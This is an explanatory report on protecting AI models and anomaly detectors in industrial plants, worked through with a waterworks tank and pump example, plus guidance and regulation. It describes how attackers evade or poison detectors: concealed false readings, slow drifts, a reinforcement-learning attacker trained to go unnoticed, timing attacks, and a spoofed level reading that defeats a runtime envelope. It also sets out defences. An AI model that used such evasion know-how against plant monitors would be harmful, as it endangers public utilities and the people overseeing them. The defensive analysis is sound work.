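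It is doubtful that different detectors fail independently. Ghosh and colleagues report that only 12% of the false readings they developed against a decision tree worked on a CNN, which seems to favour combining the two. But attacks make up almost exactly 12% of the samples, and two very different attack methods gave the same figure, 12.14%. The CNN would produce that result if it classified every sample as normal and so missed every concealed attack. Without separate results for attack and normal samples, the figure is poor evidence for combining detectors.

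Malikussaid and Sutiyo combined an ensemble with a more complete form of adversarial training. A reinforcement-learning attacker is trained to disrupt a plant model without being detected, and it receives the detector's anomaly score after each step. The ensemble, made up of an LSTM, an autoencoder and an isolation forest, then trains on the attacks the attacker has found, and the cycle repeats. Half of each training batch is normal data, and a fifth is older attacks, included so that the detectors can still recognise them.

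In the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, the attacker found a two-stage attack that raised the coolant flow slowly for 90 minutes, then changed two other settings together. Repeated training raised the three-detector ensemble's F1 on this attack from 0.65 to 0.89 and cut the detection delay from more than 20 minutes to three and a half. Removing the LSTM lowered F1 to 0.82, and removing the autoencoder lowered it to 0.80, so the training contributed more than either of these detectors.

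Malikussaid and Sutiyo acknowledge that they tested the defenders on the same attacks used to train them, and argue that the process of finding weaknesses matters more than the score. That is a good reason to use their method to find a detector's weaknesses before an intruder does. Showing that the finished detector is robust would require training the attacker against the final version and finding that it still fails.

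Results from a simulated plant may also not hold in a real one. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely based the disturbances on a threat model rather than ordinary equipment faults, and limited each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the conventional statistical and machine-learning detectors scored perfectly on six of seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels, while neural detectors scored 0.89 or better on two. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real facility, and the neural detectors did worst. The two processes differ, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the drop, but a plant should test a detector on its own equipment before relying on a simulated score.

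### Signed readings and screened training data

A digital signature lets the detector confirm that a reading came from a particular device and that nobody changed it on the way. If the signature also covers a time and a serial number, an intruder on the network cannot replay old readings as new. The key must stay secret for this protection to work, but the method need not.

Kravchik and Shabtai list several ways to falsify a sensor: replacing it, reprogramming it, changing its calibration, influencing it from outside, or sending false data over its connection. Signatures stop false data on the connection and expose a replacement that lacks the key. Malikussaid and Sutiyo recommend chips that generate the key from tiny physical variations in their own silicon, which makes it very hard to copy. Signatures don't expose a changed calibration, because the genuine sensor still signs its wrong readings.

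An intruder can also change when signed values arrive without altering the values themselves. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) studies such attacks on industrial network detectors and notes that earlier work on concealment did not address timing. A detector can reject messages that are more than, say, five seconds old, but on a congested network it will also discard some genuine readings.

Signatures also protect training data. If the historian stores each reading with its signature, engineers can verify the records before retraining and find any that an intruder changed months earlier. Signatures don't reveal readings that were already false when the sensor signed them, so engineers also need to screen the values.

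The simplest screen, which excludes readings that raised an alarm, usually failed to stop the gradual poisoning described earlier. A physical screen, which checks the level reading against the measured flows, is harder to pass but can still miss small shifts. If the intruder shifts our tank's level reading by 10 centimetres over a day in which 960 cubic metres flow in and 960 flow out, the shift corresponds to 5 cubic metres of water. Errors of 1% in the two flow meters can add up to 19 cubic metres, so the screen would not detect the shift. A weekly measurement by hand, accurate to a centimetre, would reveal it before the next retraining.

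### A simple controller that takes over

A runtime envelope is a set of limits within which a learned controller may operate freely. A monitor watches the process, and a simple controller takes over when the process nears a limit. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, so the plant can stay safe even if an attacker controls everything the learned controller does. Control engineers often call this a simplex architecture.

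Suppose a learned model controls our tank's pump and the PLC's ordinary program is the backup. The water level at which the backup takes over must leave it enough time to act. The water rises at most 2 metres an hour, or 3.3 centimetres a minute. If the monitor checks the level every minute and the pump takes up to another minute to stop, the water can rise 6.7 centimetres after crossing the limit. A limit of 4.8 metres therefore keeps the water below 4.87 metres, under the rim at 5 metres, regardless of the model's output. An attacker who knows the limit cannot make the tank overflow by deceiving the model, but could repeatedly push the water to the limit and wear out the pump by triggering takeovers.

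The lower limit takes more planning, because a backup that waits until the tank is nearly empty may be unable to refill it in time. If the town draws 160 cubic metres an hour for three hours each evening and the pump delivers 100, the level falls 3.6 metres even with the pump running, so the tank must hold at least that much when the evening peak begins. If the peak starts at 18:00 and a falsified weather forecast has led the model to stop filling at 2.5 metres, the backup has to add 1.1 metres. This takes 55 minutes while the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour, so the backup must take over by 17:05.

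Stricter limits cost money. The model is meant to save electricity by choosing when to pump, and it has less choice if the tank must be nearly full at six. If the backup takes over every afternoon, the operator gains little from the model.

The envelope fails when the level reading is false. If an intruder holds the reported level at 3.9 metres, the monitor never receives a reading of 4.8 metres, and the tank overflows after 55 minutes. Switching to the backup earlier would not help, because the backup uses the same reading. If the backup takes over at 4.8 metres, the envelope can tolerate readings up to 13 centimetres too low.

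A limit on pumping time reduces this dependence. If the tank starts at 2 metres and nobody draws water, the water takes 90 minutes to reach the rim, so a timer that stops the pump just before then prevents an overflow whatever the sensor reports during filling. But a normal filling from 2 to 4 metres takes 100 minutes when the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour, so the timer would also interrupt ordinary operation. The timer also depends on a correct reading at the start. If the sensor reports 2 metres when the tank already holds 4, the water can reach the rim in 50 minutes, well before the timer stops the pump. The float switch would still stop the pump, because it responds to the water directly and not to the reported level.

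## What should operators do, and what does the law require?

Most advice on using AI safely in a plant is voluntary, and most binding plant security rules don't address AI separately. CISA and its partner agencies based their December 2025 guidance on four principles: understand AI, consider its use in OT, establish governance and assurance, and embed oversight and failsafe practices. Each operator has to turn these into steps for its own equipment.

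Suppose our waterworks wants a model that predicts pump failures a month ahead from vibration, bearing temperature and power consumption. Staff would use its warnings to schedule repairs. An attacker might suppress the warnings while a pump wears out, trigger false ones that lead to needless repairs, or use the model's connection to break into the plant's systems.

### Does the pump need a model?

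CISA tells operators to check whether an established technique meets their needs before turning to AI. For a pump, that could be a fixed vibration alarm. Suppose a pump fails once in five years and each unexpected failure costs $20,000, an average of $4,000 a year. If the alarm gives useful warning of 60% of failures and an AI model gives useful warning of 80%, the model saves a further $800 a year, which would hardly cover the cost of keeping it accurate. A company with 50 such pumps would save a further $40,000 a year and might reasonably buy the model.

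Not using the model prevents every attack on it. Simple detectors also did nearly as well as neural networks on SWaT, but those tests measured detection of attacks rather than wear, so the waterworks should compare the two methods on its own maintenance records.

If the model still looks worthwhile, staff should write down what it must achieve, and do so before they buy it. In CISA's fictional generator example, the company wants maintenance costs to fall by 15% and limits the data traffic to 80% of the network's capacity. Without such figures, it is hard to show later that the model has failed.

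### Questions for the vendor

The contract should include the two terms mentioned earlier, a duty to disclose signs of improper advice and a way to switch the AI off. CISA also wants operators to settle these points:

- Which functions use AI, where does each model run, and who supplied it?
- Does the product work without the internet or the vendor's cloud?
- Where does the plant's data go, who can read it, and may the vendor train models on it?

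Operators should also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. It can reveal a library with a known flaw, but not a backdoor in a model's weights. The experiments with backdoored detectors show why the choice of supplier matters, but they did not test whether contract terms help, so this step is based on judgement.

Depending on a vendor is risky even without an attack. In 2026 the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, asked practitioners what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), 58% said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year. The waterworks should also ask what would still work if the vendor went out of business.

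### Sending data out without a way back

The pump model is only advisory, so it suits the one-way arrangement that CISA encourages. The historian could send a copy of the pump readings to a server outside the OT network, where the model would run. A data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, can enforce the one-way flow.

Installing a data diode has the firmest basis of these steps because its protection depends on how the device is built, not on how a model behaves. An engineer can test it by trying to send data back through it. But a diode lets false readings out along with true ones, and it protects the plant only if there is no other route in, such as a vendor's remote-access account or an infected memory stick.

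### Testing off-line, then with real controllers

The waterworks should first run the model on old maintenance records, in date order so that it never learns from later records. Next, engineers connect it to a spare PLC and a simulated pump, an arrangement called hardware in the loop. This can reveal late messages or a badly handled loss of connection, which the old records would not show. CISA advises operators to move a system into the working plant for further testing only after it has performed well enough elsewhere.

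Testers should falsify some readings at each stage, including a vibration reading that drifts downward over several weeks. They should test on the plant's own equipment, partly because Blakely's neural detectors did much worse on a real facility than on a simulator.

As with attack detectors, a trial in the working plant measures false warnings better than missed failures. Ten pumps that each fail once in five years produce an average of two failures a year, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

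### Logs and human checks

CISA recommends recording the model's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The log preserves evidence that a data historian may lack, though it does not block an attack. For a model that uses summary values, the log takes little storage. Ten readings a minute come to about 5.3 million numbers a year, or 42 megabytes at eight bytes each. Raw vibration signals, which instruments may sample thousands of times a second, take up far more space.

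Before each repair, a person should check the bearing with a handheld vibration meter and approve the work through the usual maintenance procedure. This limits the harm from false warnings. It does not help when an attacker suppresses real warnings, because there is then no proposed repair to approve.

The waterworks therefore has to keep some scheduled inspections. If a worn bearing is detectable for two months before it fails, inspections every six months would catch a third of the failures that the model misses, and inspections every three months would catch two-thirds. These fractions depend on an assumed rate of wear, and the rule that a human should decide also rests mainly on judgement.

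### When to stop relying on the model

CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to systems without AI. For the pump model, that means going back to the vibration alarm and scheduled inspections. Engineers should set the threshold before they install the model, because once the plant depends on it, there will be reasons to delay reverting.

Suppose the vendor promises one false warning per pump per year and the company has 20 pumps. Staff should then expect about 1.7 false warnings a month. If these occur independently, a month with five or more will happen by chance about once in three years. Five a month is a reasonable limit because staff would rarely retire a model that was performing as promised, but would soon notice one that had become much worse.

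That limit would not catch a model that an attacker had stopped from raising alarms. A second threshold should cover misses, for example two worn bearings in a year that inspectors found and the model did not. Both numbers are judgements, but the waterworks can set strict ones because it loses little by reverting. A model that controls the pump would also need the kind of runtime envelope described in the previous section.

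### Running the plant by hand

CISA also wants operators' safety and incident-response procedures to cover failures of the AI system and ways to bypass or replace it. The waterworks could rehearse this by switching the model off for a month. It should also rehearse a worse case, in which staff have lost the SCADA system or no longer trust it.

When the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour, the level in our tank takes 150 minutes to fall from 4 metres to 2 and 100 minutes to rise again. Running the tank by hand for 48 hours would therefore require somebody to switch the pump on or off about 23 times, day and night. A town with ten such tanks would need somebody to do this about 230 times, probably at several sites.

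In the 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition cited the 15% figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report of 17 November 2026, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

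Security chiefs were more confident than practitioners. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the whole office network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated OT, and 62% expected to run temporarily on manual controls. The chiefs and practitioners answered different questions, because a plant that loses its office network may still have SCADA. But the 62% are relying on manual operation, which many practitioners doubt or have never tried.

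SANS reported in 2023 that a higher share of organisations, 56%, had a documented and exercised plan to run in a reduced or manual capacity. The 2023 question had no 48-hour minimum and also counted reduced operation, so the two figures do not show a decline.

The 15% figure also has little bearing on giving up an AI component, because SCADA and the PLC keep working if the waterworks switches off its pump model. The figure matters more for a plant where a learned controller has replaced the conventional one, or where an intruder has reached SCADA as well as the model.

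Testing resilience plans seems to help organisations recover faster, though the evidence is indirect. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and have fully integrated OT into their recovery planning, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the respondents' own estimates, and organisations that test their plans may also have more staff and money.

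The people who would carry out the response are often missing from OT exercises. Leaders required IT security staff to take part in 83% of these exercises, but required plant managers and front-line engineers and operators to take part in only 58%. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe risk. SANS recommends quarterly exercises led by engineers.

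Preparation specific to AI is even rarer. In the Takepoint survey that Nozomi Networks sponsored, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools against manipulation or supply-chain compromise, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation, which a company can do without buying a security product.

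### What zero trust adds

Zero trust is a security approach in which no user or device gets access merely by being inside the network. Defenders assume an intruder is already inside and try to limit where that intruder can go. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with four other US departments and agencies, explains how to apply the approach to plants. CISA calls blanket use of zero-trust tools designed for offices "neither reasonable nor feasible" in OT.

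The work starts with an inventory of devices, software and connections. At the waterworks, this should include the pump model, the feed that supplies it and everything that depends on its output. Inventory tools for OT mostly monitor existing traffic, because an active scan can knock an old controller offline.

Some evidence suggests that inventories help. In a Honeywell survey, 42% of organisations with a good inventory had recovered from their most significant incident within six hours, compared with 25% of the others. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) points out that the second group had only 91 respondents and that well-organised companies may simply do many things well.

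Operators can also restrict which data points a model can read or write. If the pump model has to run inside the OT network, the PLC can let it read vibration, temperature and power but not change the level at which the pump stops. An attacker who controls the model could then give bad advice but could not use the model's account to overfill the tank.

CISA also advises against connecting the office's login system to the plant's, so that a stolen office password does not give access to both. In the 2026 SANS survey, the compromise of credentials shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most frequently cited type of incident, at 31% each.

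Strict access control can be dangerous if it locks out an operator while a tank is filling. CISA therefore treats emergency access as essential and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal checks, expire quickly and leave a detailed record. It also recommends that each section of the network be able to run on its own. A pump, for example, should keep working if someone cuts its link to the AI model, the office or the vendor.

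Like a digital signature, zero trust does not establish that a reading is true, so the waterworks needs the handheld meter as well.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

The main binding rules are the EU's AI Act and NIS2 cybersecurity directive, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American grid, and America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 for US water systems.

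| Rule or guidance | Who it covers | Separate duties for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | Yes | Binding, with high-risk duties for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors in the EU | No | Binding through national laws |
| CIP standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | No | Binding |
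| America's Water Infrastructure Act | US community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | No | Binding |
| CISA's AI principles | Operators with AI in OT | Yes | Voluntary |
| CISA's zero-trust guide | Any organisation with OT | No | Recommendations |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Yes | Voluntary |

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's explanatory recitals give water-pressure monitoring systems as an example. A model that shuts down a pump to prevent damage probably falls into this category, while one that only helps to schedule the pump's repairs probably doesn't.

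Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Measures to achieve robustness may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback to conventional control could count towards compliance.

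The article sets no minimum score. This is understandable, since testing against fixed attacks reveals so little, but it means makers and regulators must argue over what is appropriate. Technical standards could settle some of these arguments, but CISA observes that international AI standards mostly concern IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure.

According to the recitals, tools intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. So an anomaly detector sold only to spot intruders does not become high-risk by protecting a waterworks, and Article 15 does not apply to it on that ground. Yet researchers have repeatedly evaded such detectors in tests. If the detector also stops the pump when it finds a dangerous fault, it has a second purpose and the exclusion may not cover it.

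Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A waterworks that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to trace slow data poisoning. If the waterworks connects a maintenance model to the automatic shutdown, against the vendor's stated purpose, and this makes the model high-risk, the waterworks becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

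The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the National Law Review reported in July. Until the duties apply, NIS2 is the more immediate concern for a European waterworks.

NIS2 requires organisations to manage cybersecurity risks in proportion to their size and exposure. The required measures include supplier security, access control, backups and crisis management, and senior managers must approve and oversee them. Several of CISA's voluntary steps therefore resemble legal duties in the EU, although NIS2 does not require testing whether false data can mislead a model. The directive generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees, or with an annual turnover and balance sheet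 both above €10 million, which leaves out many small municipal utilities.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the CIP standards, which cover areas including electronic access, changes to systems, supplier risk and recovery plans. They focus on computers whose loss or misuse would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A model that adjusts generators could meet that test, but a day-ahead demand forecast may well not, even though it is exposed to falsified weather data. Many of the controls still apply to other equipment inside the same protected network as a covered computer, but they do more to secure the computer running a model than to keep the model's outputs accurate.

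American water utilities have lighter duties. The 2018 law requires the larger ones to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to review the assessment every five years. They must also have an emergency plan, but the law doesn't require any particular technical controls.

CISA refers operators to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile is for organisations of all kinds and covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

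### Do compulsory rules reduce harm?

The SANS survey *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. The rules may do more to limit damage than to prevent break-ins, since many concern recovery, access and monitoring.

The finding rests on a small number of cases. Of the survey's 330 respondents, 22%, or about 73, reported an incident. About nine of those incidents (13%) led to financial loss or data compromise, and about six (8%) led to a risk to safety or reliability, so a change of only a few cases would halve either number. Regulated companies may also be larger and richer. Christopher once worked on the CIP standards at the federal energy regulator, so he knows the subject well but is not a complete outsider to it.

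In Honeywell's survey of 603 leaders, 74% of organisations that had passed every compliance audit reported a significant incident, against 73% of those with failures or findings. A clean audit is therefore a poor sign that an operator will avoid incidents. This does not contradict Christopher's result, because the survey compares good and bad audits instead of regulated and unregulated sites, and counts incidents without measuring the damage.

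### The objection from small utilities

Small utilities pay more per household for security than large ones. A $50,000 project costs ten cents a household in a city of 500,000 households and $50 in a town of 1,000. The most common obstacle to secure remote access in Christopher's survey was a lack of time, money or staff, which 60% of respondents named. Small compliance programmes, with fewer than ten facilities, accounted for nearly 40% of possible rule violations. Christopher takes this as a sign that they may need more resources, but we can't tell whether they broke the rules more often than larger programmes without knowing what share of all programmes were small.

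John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, raised a related objection, telling The IT Nerd that the coalition's recommendations are good but were needed 15 or 20 years ago. He argues that many old systems are hard to replace, and that operators cannot even isolate some of them without disrupting an essential service. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 leaders, 42% called unpatchable equipment their biggest cybersecurity risk, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

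The coalition responds by asking for better funding for under-resourced operators. CISA's zero-trust guide offers more immediate help. It accepts substitutes such as separate monitoring where an old device cannot support modern controls, and it advises replacing equipment gradually through normal purchasing. Because inventory tools for every part of a network may cost too much, it suggests placing sensors where they cover the largest or most important parts.

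Buying more security products may not help. The large operators in the Palo Alto Networks survey run seven security tools on average, and 59% of respondents said their tools made operations more complicated.

A small waterworks can also choose not to use AI. A vibration alarm may be enough for its pump, and would avoid the vendor questions, tests and retraining. According to the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, the attacks on American water systems up to early August 2026 came through PLCs exposed to the internet. Taking the tank's PLC off the internet and changing its default password cost little and would do more against such attacks than protecting a model.

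Practising manual operation mostly takes staff time. That time is hard to spare where two people run the whole works, and a neighbouring utility may have to lend someone for the day. But those two people will have to work the pump by hand if the controls fail, and finding out that they can't would do less harm in a drill than in a real failure.
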